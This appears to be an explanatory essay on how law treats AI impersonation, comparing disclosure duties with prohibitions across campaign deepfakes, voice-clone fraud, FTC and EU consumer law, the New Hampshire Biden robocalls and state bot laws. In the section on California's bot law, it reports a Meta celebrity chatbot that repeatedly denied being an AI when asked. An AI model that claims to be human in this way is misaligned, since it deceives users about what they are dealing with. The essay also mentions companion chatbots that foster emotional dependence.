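# Disclosure or prohibition: how law should treat AI that impersonates humans

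## What counts as AI impersonation, and what do the two kinds of rule require?

AI impersonation means copying a real person's face, voice or words, or letting a machine pass as human without copying anyone in particular. Generative AI has made both cheap. Swindlers use impersonation to get money, and campaigns use it to attack opponents. Some companies build it into chatbots that people want to keep talking to. Legislatures have mostly either required a notice that the content or speaker is artificial, or banned the impersonation with or without a notice.

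A campaign ad from March 2026 shows what is at stake in choosing between disclosure and prohibition. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released an 85-second AI-generated video in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, seems to speak into the camera. Dale reported for CNN, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, that the fake Talarico reads out tweets the real one had posted years earlier and adds remarks he appears never to have made, such as "oh, this one is so touching". The words "AI GENERATED" appear in a bottom corner for almost the whole ad, in small and mostly faint type. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that he missed them on first viewing.

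If the committee had run those words in large type across the top of the screen for all 85 seconds, viewers who read them would not have believed that Talarico had filmed himself admiring his old tweets. But his opponents would still have been using his face and voice without his permission, and viewers still couldn't have told the real tweets from the invented asides, because the label would have covered both. Farid's objection that seeing a candidate read the tweets "lands differently" would also still have partly applied.

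### Two kinds of impersonation

Impersonation of a particular person means AI output that presents the face, voice or words of an identifiable person who did not produce them. Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, distinguishes three roles in it: the operator who runs the system, the target whom it imitates, and the audience who sees or hears the result. The target has to be someone nameable, though not always directly. Cloning the voice of a television character, on this account, impersonates the actor behind it. The best-known product of such imitation is the deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that would falsely appear authentic. (The legal definition in the EU's AI Act also takes in fabricated objects, places and events.)

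An AI system passes as human when its operator presents it in a way that leads people to take it for a human being, though not for any particular person. An example is a customer-service agent with an invented name and a friendly manner that turns out to be software. How human a system needs to seem depends on its job. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) argues that a scheduling assistant is just as useful when it is open about being a machine, while a robot teacher or therapeutic companion might need some pretence of humanity, after the user has given informed consent.

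A phone call in which a cloned voice holds a live conversation can involve both kinds of impersonation, but EU law sets a separate duty for each. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the provider, who puts a system on the market, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The deployer, who uses a system professionally, must tell people when they are seeing or hearing a deepfake. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

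### From disclosure to prohibition

A disclosure duty requires someone to tell people that content or a speaker is artificial, and the act is lawful if they do. A prohibition forbids the act even if it is truthfully labelled. Stefani Langehennig, who studies AI policy at the University of Denver, compares the two in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), with the example of a fabricated campaign video in which a candidate admits to taking a bribe. Louisiana's law of June 2026 would let the ad run with a clear warning about AI, but under Maryland's law of May 2026 the warning would not by itself make the ad lawful.

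Disclosure rules are much more common than prohibitions. Langehennig cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found election deepfake laws in 31 states by June 2026. Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* adds Oregon to the prohibiting group. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, describes labelling as a compromise between protecting people from deception and preserving free expression, artistic freedom and innovation. The drawback is that a label also serves as permission to use synthetic media. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told CNN that campaigns are starting to treat synthetic media as something they can use openly if they tell viewers.

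Many rules fall between pure disclosure and pure prohibition. A legislature can make the fake itself the offence and let a label excuse it. For a campaign that labels its ads, this has the same effect as a disclosure duty. If the label is missing, however, the law treats the campaign as having circulated an unlawful fake and can punish it accordingly. Louisiana has elements of both approaches. A campaign call that reproduces a public figure's voice must disclose this at the start, and a first breach brings a civil fine of up to $2,500. Leaving the warning off an ad that damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters can lead to two years in prison. Even a labelled ad remains subject to Louisiana's other laws.

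A different kind of rule makes impersonation unlawful unless the person copied has agreed to it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Bukingolts cites, requires consent from the targets of voice cloning. Labeling the clone as AI doesn't satisfy this kind of rule if the operator never got the target's consent. Nor does satisfying a consent rule guarantee compliance with a disclosure duty. A candidate who has her own voice cloned for campaign calls has given consent, but a disclosure duty could still require her to tell the people who answer that the voice is AI-generated.

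Other laws depend on the operator's purpose. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election if the maker had an "intent to deceive" and meant to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Labelling the video is not a formal defence, which is why Texas appears among the prohibiting states. But a large, clear label is good evidence that the maker did not mean to deceive, so the statute may in practice allow much of what a disclosure duty would. The Talarico ad fell outside the 30 days in any case, because it was released in March for a November election.

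Maryland's prohibition applies only if the offender acts knowingly or recklessly, produces materially false information, and has an aim such as influencing how someone votes. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but does not define that harm. Langehennig points out that misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically violate the law.

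These variations correspond to moral considerations that philosophers have distinguished independently. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), De Ruiter judges a deepfake by whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. Consent rules address the first consideration, labels the second, and intent requirements the third. De Ruiter considers the most distinctive wrong to be portraying people in ways they would be unwilling to appear, which a label does not address.

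### Harm with and without false belief

A truthful label works by correcting a false belief, so it can prevent harm that occurs only because someone mistakes something artificial for real. It does little about harm that occurs even when everyone knows the thing is artificial. Real cases often involve both kinds of harm.

One example of AI impersonation is a cloned voice that asks for money. *AI Automatons* (2025), a paper on AI systems that imitate humans, cites a news report about a couple in Regina, Canada, who said that a possible AI voice scam had nearly cost them $9,400. Victims of such a scam pay only because they believe the voice belongs to someone they know, such as a grandson. A label identifying the voice as AI would prevent the loss, but a scammer won't provide one.

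A label is less effective against the fake confession, because a viewer may believe both that the footage is genuine and that the candidate took a bribe, and the words "AI-generated" contradict only the first belief. Langehennig makes this point about Louisiana's warning, which discloses how an ad was made but not whether its accusations are true. The label "AI GENERATED" would be equally accurate on a real quotation stripped of its context and on an invented one, as two other campaign videos illustrate. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the Republican committee published a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grinning and repeating "Every day gets better for us". According to WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), Schumer had said those words to a news site, which published them only as text, and had gone on to explain that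 his party had prepared for a fight over health care. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes a deepfake in which a Republican campaign in Georgia has Senator Jon Ossoff appear to say of farms, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram".

The harm of a sexual deepfake may not depend on deception. Viewers often know that it is fake, but the person shown is still just as exposed. Benn, in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, observes that people overwhelmingly use the technique to make pornography, although the public outcry has been about politics and trust. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, considers an imaginary case borrowed from the philosopher Carl Öhman. Someone makes a pornographic deepfake from another person's public photographs, using technology which guarantees that nobody else, including the person shown, will ever learn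 of it. Kirkpatrick argues that the maker still wrongs that person by usurping their authority over the use of their own image. He concedes that some readers will not share this intuition and will not be persuaded. This would be a wrong without any harm, which is a stronger claim than the distinction between the two sorts of harm requires. A label would do little in this case, because it could inform only the person who made the fake.

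A companion chatbot is built to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user, who usually knows from the start that it is software. *AI Automatons* also cites a study of mental health harms from emotional dependence on one such chatbot, Replika. If users become dependent on something they already know is a machine, telling them again may change little. They may still believe something false, for instance that the machine cares about them, but a notice that reads "you are talking to AI" does not directly deny it. EU law has a prohibition here as well as a disclosure duty, since the AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and harm their autonomy. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* suggests that systems which profess emotions or beliefs may already fall under that ban.

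The victims differ too. A voice scam harms the person who hears the call, a fake confession can mislead voters and ruin the candidate, and a sexual deepfake injures the person depicted. Convincing fakes can also harm the public by undermining recordings, which Kirkpatrick describes as a backstop that corrects false testimony and discourages lying. Farid similarly said of the Schumer ad that politicians who post deepfakes give people good reason to doubt the real footage they post later.

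A label informs only the viewer, though it can indirectly help the person depicted, to the extent that viewers who read it think no worse of that person. Its effect on the public is less certain. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues that labelling could put people in a better position to know what is true, and concludes that public platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content. Labels on other people's deepfakes do not settle the dispute Sekwenz describes, in which a politician caught on genuine video claims that AI made it.

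### What a label must do to work

Here, a label is a visible or audible notice that content or a speaker is AI. A watermark, in the technical sense, is a signal embedded in the image, sound or text itself that software can detect. Provenance metadata is information attached to a file, sometimes with a digital signature, about where the content came from and how it was made or altered. NIST, the US standards agency, reviews all three in a 2024 report on synthetic content. People cannot read imperceptible watermarks or metadata, so a platform or app must turn them into a label before they can inform anyone. The EU's draft code of practice, as Sekwenz describes it, calls for providers to use both watermarks and metadata and leaves the visible label to deployers.

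Conzola and Wogalter's *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (2001) models how a warning passes from a source through a channel to a receiver, who must pay attention to it, understand it, believe it, be motivated by it and finally act. Any stage can become a bottleneck. An AI label goes through similar stages. Someone must apply it, it must survive copying, and viewers must notice it, understand it, believe it and change their judgement because of it. Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeed, so small losses compound. If a label succeeded nine times in ten at each of the six steps, it would change viewers' judgement in about 53 cases out of 100.

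A disclosure rule can fail because the advertiser doesn't comply. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a 43-second ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which AI-generated likenesses of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walk through a park and make themselves look bad. New York law requires political communications to disclose such use of AI. The ad doesn't, and the state Democratic Party filed a complaint in August.

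A label can also be lost when content is copied. The European Commission's guidance on elections recommends that labels stay attached when users share content on the same platform, but that offers no protection once someone records the screen and posts the clip elsewhere. Viewers may also overlook a label that is still attached. A professor of digital forensics missed the Talarico label, and Farid doubted that people scrolling through a feed would do better.

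How viewers understand a label depends on its wording. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises earlier research in which participants correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI-made content but took "Deepfake" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. A law that required the label "Deepfake" could therefore make an honest film-maker look deceptive. Viewers may also understand a label but distrust whoever applied it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect of credibility warnings on disputed content depends partly on whether people trust the source of the warning.

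Even a label that people believe may not change their judgement. In the experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages persuaded readers about as well with an AI label as without one. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the content. A policy argument may be sound whoever or whatever wrote it, so a reader who accepts it has not necessarily made a mistake. But a fabricated confession is not evidence against a candidate, so the label has failed if viewers who know the confession is fake still think less of the candidate because of it.

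## When does a truthful disclosure cure deception under fraud and consumer law?

Long before generative AI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had to decide when a truthful notice cures a misleading advertisement. The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Disclosure can cure deception if it reaches people and corrects what they believe, but an unfair practice may remain unlawful even when everyone knows the truth.

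### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement that the agency and advertising lawyers still use. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, on a point material to them. Suppose a company advertises a sleep supplement on podcasts with a clone of a famous singer's voice. The clone says, "I take it every night," but the singer has never heard of the product.

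The FTC would begin with the ad's two claims, that the singer is speaking and that she uses the supplement. Both are false. The agency needs to find only that the ad is likely to mislead, so it doesn't have to produce a listener who was deceived. A seller who has created a false impression can also mislead by leaving out the fact that would correct it. The company therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that the ad never called the recording genuine.

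A company isn't liable for every odd reading of its ad, but if reasonable people could take the message in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. When a seller aims at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. For example, it says terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. If the supplement company aimed its ad at people in their eighties, the FTC would ask whether they could be expected to recognise a clone. The agency generally leaves obvious exaggeration alone. But if the clone said the supplement had made her sleep for a hundred years, listeners wouldn't believe the claim but might still believe that the singer had agreed to make it.

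The last requirement is materiality, meaning that the false point is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It also treats materiality and injury as one concept, because consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception. Someone who bought the supplement only because of the singer is injured even if it helps her sleep.

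The unlabelled ad easily fails this test. It would also break the FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews, which bars businesses from creating celebrity testimonials that misrepresent whether the celebrity has used the product.

An AI system that passes as human raises a harder question, because the seller may never expressly claim that it is human. The 1983 statement cites a case in which the FTC found that the setting of a sale, together with buyers' expectations, could deceive them unless the car dealer disclosed clearly and early that a late-model car was used. A support agent called "Emma" who makes small talk may similarly lead customers to expect a human. Whether it is material that Emma is software depends on the service. A customer who wants a parcel traced may not care, but someone paying by the minute to talk to a sympathetic stranger almost certainly does.

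### Small print and prominent labels

Suppose the company adds "Voice generated by AI" in small type at the foot of the podcast's episode notes. The words are true, but the FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, which it describes as looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Fine print may be insufficient for the same reason, and a pro forma disclaimer may not cure the deception either. Most listeners will hear the singer's voice without opening the notes.

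The FTC usually requires a disclosure to be clear and conspicuous. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, define this as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Under the Guides, the disclosure should come in the same form as the claim, so a spoken claim needs a spoken correction, and nothing else in the ad should contradict it. It is doubtful that the faint "AI GENERATED" in the corner of the Talarico video would meet this standard, but the standard doesn't govern that video because consumer law covers commerce. The FTC (2016) confined its policy to commercial speech when it applied the deception test to advertisements that don't look like advertisements.

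The timing of a disclosure also matters. Under the 1983 statement, a seller who uses deception to make first contact with a buyer may have broken the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. A company that let the clone talk for 50 seconds before disclosing it would have kept people listening by deceiving them.

In the last version, the company opens the ad with a clear spoken notice, "The voice you are about to hear is AI-generated." Nearly everyone hears and understands it. Listeners may still think that the singer endorses the supplement, since performers can license AI copies of their voices. The notice corrects their belief about how the company made the recording, but the supplement sells because listeners believe the singer uses it. A better notice would say, "This is an AI imitation. The singer does not use this product and has no connection with it." That would probably cure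 the deception about the endorsement, though some doubt remains because the clone then says the opposite in a very persuasive voice. And if the supplement doesn't help people sleep, no notice about the voice excuses the company for claiming that it does.

### False endorsement

The singer could bring her own case under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which allows false endorsement claims when an advertisement is likely to confuse people about whether someone sponsors or approves a product. Celebrities used it against imitators long before voice cloning. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), a federal appeals court accepted the singer Tom Waits's claim over a corn chip commercial in which another singer imitated his gravelly voice. Deceived customers can't sue under the Act because it protects commercial interests, but a celebrity's lawsuit may protect them indirectly.

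Courts are wary of disclaimers in these cases. In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a federal court in New York ruled for Woody Allen over advertisements that featured a look-alike, even though one version had a small notice crediting a look-alike agency. The court still allowed the look-alike to work where a clear disclaimer would prevent confusion. Two years later, in *Home Box Office v. Showtime*, a federal appeals court held that a trademark infringer that wants to keep using the mark with a disclaimer must produce evidence that the disclaimer would significantly reduce confusion. If a court applied this rule to the supplement company, the company might need a survey of listeners to defend even its most prominent notice.

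If the notice does prevent confusion, the claim for false endorsement fails, but the singer may have another claim that does not depend on confusion. *Is This Real?* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley, notes that AI impersonation can often violate the right of publicity, which protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness or voice.

### Unfair practices

A practice can be unfair without deceiving anyone. According to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, the FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefit to consumers does not outweigh it. Consumers' beliefs matter to this test mainly because they affect whether consumers can avoid the injury.

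Disclosure sometimes makes an injury avoidable. The FTC's rule on home insulation, which the 1983 statement discusses, requires sellers to test their products by a set method and advertise the result. The agency based this general duty on unfairness, because buyers couldn't protect themselves from a poor choice until they had a standard measure.

Knowing about a danger isn't always enough to avoid it. A debt collector's AI agent might disclose that it is an AI and then call a debtor 40 times a day. The debtor isn't deceived, but he can't reasonably avoid the calls if he needs to keep his phone on for work. The FTC could plausibly call this unfair, although it would have to show that the injury was substantial and that benefits to consumers didn't outweigh it. Unfairness is therefore a possible but demanding basis for forbidding labelled impersonation.

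### The European test

The EU's counterpart, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, uses the average consumer as its standard, someone who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive that consumer even though each statement is correct. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. Hiding important information, or presenting it unclearly or ambiguously, can count as a misleading omission. The supplement company's small print would therefore probably fail in the EU for much the same reason as in the United States.

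How well courts expect the average consumer to cope with small print depends on how attentive and rational they assume that person to be. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the average consumer need not be a perfectly rational economic agent and that cognitive biases can impair their decisions. This leaves room to argue that a familiar voice sways people even after they have heard a disclaimer. The directive also protects groups that are particularly vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, by requiring courts to consider how an average member of the group would respond.

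Like US law, the directive prohibits more than deception. It also forbids aggressive practices, in which a trader significantly impairs someone's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. A truthful label on the debt collector's agent would not make its 40 calls less aggressive.

The directive also has an annex of practices that are banned as unfair in all circumstances, with no need to prove their effect on the average consumer. One is a trader falsely presenting itself as a consumer, which a company would do if its chatbots posed on a forum as satisfied customers. The ban doesn't apply if a chatbot says it belongs to the company, because it then isn't posing as a customer. Article 50 of the AI Act adds separate duties to disclose AI.

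### Fraud

Federal wire fraud law forbids using interstate communications, such as a phone call or the internet, in a scheme to obtain money or property through materially false statements. The offender must intend to defraud, and the maximum sentence is normally 20 years in prison. The law applies whether the false voice comes from a voice clone or a human mimic.

This is in effect a prohibition defined by purpose. A person who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money commits the offence because of what he is trying to do. If the law also required him to disclose that the voice was artificial, he would break that law too. A separate offence of failing to disclose may still help a prosecutor who can prove that the voice was unlabelled but can't prove intent. It could also help against companies that supply or carry the calls, if legislators extend the duty to them.

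A label also does not protect a fraudster whose other statements are false. Someone might use a chatbot openly labeled as an AI version of a famous investor to sell shares in a company that doesn't exist. The buyers know they aren't talking to the investor, but they lose their money because they believe the company is real. Conversely, selling a good supplement with a fake endorsement could be criminal fraud if the endorsement was material and the seller meant to deceive. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that wire fraud does not require an intent to cause the victim economic loss, if the defendant used a material lie to obtain money or property.

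The FTC testified in March 2026 that in 2025 it received more than a million complaints about imposter scams of all kinds, with reported losses of over $3.5 billion. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC Reports $3.5 Billion Lost to Imposter Scams in 2025* (2026) reports that people posing as government took about $920 million of this, up from $866 million the year before. Reported losses to all fraud reached a record of about $16 billion.

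These totals don't separate scammers who used an AI voice clone from those who used their own voices. They may also miss some AI impersonation, because the FTC counts investment scams separately, at over $7.9 billion, and a deepfaked celebrity promoting a worthless investment might well be counted there.

One unofficial estimate counts AI-enabled fraud separately, though it is rough at best. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a report by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, which attributes $6.3 billion of losses in 2025 to AI-enabled fraud, about 4% of the group's total. The group starts from complaints to the FBI and adjusts for victims who never report, which makes its total more than seven times the reported one. If it scaled up AI fraud by the same factor, the underlying complaints would come to only about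 $900 million. AI-enabled fraud also doesn't always involve impersonation, for example when a swindler uses a chatbot to draft emails.

### The rule against impersonating governments and businesses

The FTC also has a rule against impersonation, the *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, which took effect on 1 April 2024. It forbids people to pose as a government body, a business, or an official or agent of either, or to misrepresent a connection with one, if the falsehood is material. Much of this was already deceptive under the FTC Act, but the rule makes it easier for the agency to seek penalties and recover victims' money in court.

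The rule is a prohibition, but it applies only to false impersonation. A tax agency's clearly labelled AI assistant doesn't pose falsely as anyone, and neither does a comedian's clearly labelled imitation of a bank manager. A notice that people miss would not help, because the company would still be giving a false impression.

The rule covers a scammer who poses as a bank employee, but not one who poses as a private individual, such as a grandson. In March 2024 the FTC proposed adding individuals, citing complaints about impersonation fraud and the danger that AI-generated deepfakes would make it worse. The proposal would also have made suppliers liable for providing goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, customers would use for unlawful impersonation. This part could matter more than the extension to individuals. Wire fraud law already covers the scammer who poses as a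 grandson, but he is hard to catch. The company that sold him the voice clone may be easier to find and to collect money from.

The extension of the FTC's impersonation rule to individuals has stalled. In December 2024 the FTC gave notice of an informal hearing, which appears to be the last formal step. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists the impersonation rule as a current rulemaking but doesn't specify any changes. PolicyRisk's *FTC Keeps Mail Scams in Check with Rule Renewal* lists a 2026 notice under which the agency plans new rules on fake websites and social media accounts that pose as governments or businesses. PolicyRisk's summary doesn't mention individuals.

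### Consent to AI phone calls

Telephone law goes further than consumer law by letting people control whether they receive certain calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act.

A company that uses such a voice must therefore have the prior express consent of the person it calls, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) explains that the Act also requires callers to identify themselves and, for some calls, to offer a way to opt out. If the person who answers never agreed to such calls, opening with "I am an AI calling for Acme Windows" doesn't make the call lawful. Tennessee's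 ELVIS Act requires a different consent, from the person whose voice is cloned. Even if the singer allowed the supplement company to clone her voice, the company would still need permission from everyone it wanted to call with it.

A company could meet both requirements without mentioning AI, since naming the caller doesn't reveal that the voice is synthetic. In August 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed further rules on AI-generated calls, including disclosure to the person called. But according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*, the agency proposed in October 2025 to simplify or remove several rules on automated calls and was considering changes to the duty to give a phone number in prerecorded messages.

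The 2024 ruling is now easier to challenge. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. The National Consumer Law Center's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* advises that the agency's orders now have only persuasive authority in such challenges. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025) expects defendants to argue that a generated copy of a real person's voice isn't "artificial". That argument wouldn't help someone who sends out a recording, because the Act also covers prerecorded voices. It would matter most for AI agents that generate speech during the call.

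### The New Hampshire robocalls

In the best-known case of AI impersonation by telephone, Democratic voters in New Hampshire heard what sounded like President Biden telling them to "save your vote for the November election". The calls went out on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. The political consultant Steve Kramer had written the script, including Biden's favourite word, "malarkey". According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a street magician he knew made the recording with ElevenLabs software for $150, and a calling company then placed 9,581 calls that displayed a phone number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

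The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids showing a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The fine was not for cloning the president's voice. The FCC noted that a violation doesn't depend on the call's content, though a cloned voice may be further evidence of intent. Kramer could have received the same kind of fine for hiring a human impressionist. He claimed he had wanted to highlight the dangers of AI and push lawmakers to act (WBUR, 2024).

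New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that a jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer had admitted to making the calls but argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary, held in defiance of the national party, was a meaningless straw poll. The verdict doesn't show whether the jury accepted that argument.

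Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a group that promotes participation in elections, did better in a civil lawsuit. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found Kramer liable under federal voting and telephone law and two state election laws. One state law requires prerecorded political messages to identify who is behind them and who paid, and the other forbids callers to misrepresent where a political call comes from. The magistrate recommended $2,500 for each voter, tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly.

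All three voters realised that the call did not come from Biden, and all three voted in the primary. They could still recover because the telephone law protects people from artificial calls they haven't agreed to receive, and the Voting Rights Act also covers unsuccessful attempts to intimidate or coerce voters.

A truthful label would therefore have given Kramer only a partial defence. If the recording had begun with a statement that the voice was an AI imitation of President Biden, it would have been harder to accuse him of misrepresenting the speaker. But he would still have sent artificial-voice calls without consent, displayed someone else's number and failed to disclose who had paid for the calls. Voters might still have believed the false suggestion that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November.

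The magistrate's proposed injunction would forbid Kramer to use an automated dialling system for election calls with recordings that convincingly misrepresent what someone said, unless that person has consented. It would also require him to name the sponsor and payer of any prerecorded political message within the first 30 seconds.

The judgment is a weak precedent, however. Kramer never appeared in court, so the magistrate had to take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. She also assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a point on which courts disagree.

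In November 2025 the district judge ordered Kramer to pay the three voters a total of $22,500 and barred him from repeating the conduct nationwide. The Associated Press's *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls* reported that he refused to pay and had not paid the FCC's fine either. The fine may be harder to collect than the judgment. In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such penalties (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. AT&T*, 2026). But the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the Court relied on the fact that nobody has to pay them until the government wins a fresh trial before a jury.

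The companies that carried the calls were easier to hold accountable. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the phone network, agreed in August 2024 to pay the FCC $1 million. The League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025) describes a settlement that the court approved in May 2025 with the two other companies involved in sending them.

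## What must chatbots and synthetic media disclose under current law?

Fraud and consumer law claims depend on whether someone has misled a particular audience on a point that matters. Disclosure laws mostly drop that test and require a notice from the start. The earliest applied only to bots that sold things or sought votes, while the EU's now covers most chatbots open to the public. Several also require AI companies to mark the pictures, video and sound their systems produce.

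### California's bot law

California was the first US state to require bots to disclose that they are bots, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, forbids people to use an undisclosed bot online to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The ban applies only if the operator intends to mislead the other person about the bot's identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.

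The law is considerably narrower because it requires deception about content. Suppose a mattress company uses a chatbot called Emma for customer support on its website. If Emma quotes the right prices and describes the mattresses accurately, the company can argue that it deceived customers about who was talking but not about what was said. The law also does not cover a bot that coaxes a lonely man into describing his medical history, because the bot neither sells him anything nor seeks his vote.

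The law covers only automated accounts on websites and apps, so it doesn't apply to ordinary phone calls either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes an older California rule for automatic dialling machines. A live human voice must first name the business, ask whether the person consents to hear the recording, and say if the recording uses an artificial voice.

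An operator who discloses that it is using a bot is not liable under the bot law, provided that the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. The operator still has its duties under other laws.

In April 2018, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) analysed a broader version of the bill, which covered any bot used with the intention of misleading people, whether or not the aim was to influence a sale or a vote. That version would also have required online platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, to respond quickly, and to send regular reports to the state's Attorney General. The final law says that it imposes no duty on companies that provide online platforms.

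The law also names no enforcer and sets no fine. Mondaq notes that private individuals can't sue under it, although regulators and plaintiffs might try California's general unfair competition law. When the Assembly's privacy committee reviewed the law in 2025, it cited no cases brought under it. There may have been some, but prosecutors have little reason to use a law that has no penalty of its own and requires them to prove two kinds of intent.

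A proposed replacement for California's bot law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), would have covered any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human, whatever its purpose. The bot would have had to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully if asked, and public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2, but it stalled in a committee in August 2025. In May 2026, the central provision of the bot law, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, still had its 2018 wording.

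Even with an opening notice, a chatbot can deny being an AI when a user asks, a problem that the duty to answer truthfully would have addressed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) recounts tests by the magazine WIRED of chatbots that Meta had modelled on celebrities. Meta displayed "AI by Meta" under each character's picture and stated that AI generated the messages. When WIRED asked one of them, a chef called Max, whether he was an AI, the chatbot replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" It didn't admit to being an AI even when asked repeatedly.

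### Utah, Maine and newer state laws

Utah and Maine regulate commercial chatbots without requiring proof that anyone intended to deceive. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human. Members of licensed occupations must disclose this without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those in which people might rely on the system for medical, legal or financial advice. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A business is safe from penalties if the system itself clearly discloses that it is AI at the start and throughout the conversation.

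Under Maine's law of June 2025, anyone who uses a chatbot in trade must tell consumers clearly and conspicuously that they aren't dealing with a human if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think they are. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice, so the state can use its existing enforcement powers.

California's bot law may allow the mattress company not to disclose that Emma is a bot, as long as what Emma says about mattresses is accurate. In Utah, the company has to disclose it only if a customer asks outright. In Maine, the company has to disclose it without being asked, because a human name and small talk could mislead a reasonable customer. Utah's approach avoids bothering people who don't care, but it helps only those who already suspect they are talking to a bot.

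California has since added a rule, AB 1609, for businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's account of the year's session, these businesses must disclose when a customer is interacting with a chatbot and let customers ask for a human during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day. Access to a human may be more useful than disclosure to customers who don't want to deal with a machine.

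Some states already have separate laws on companion chatbots, and more state laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

### The EU's duty to say that one is AI

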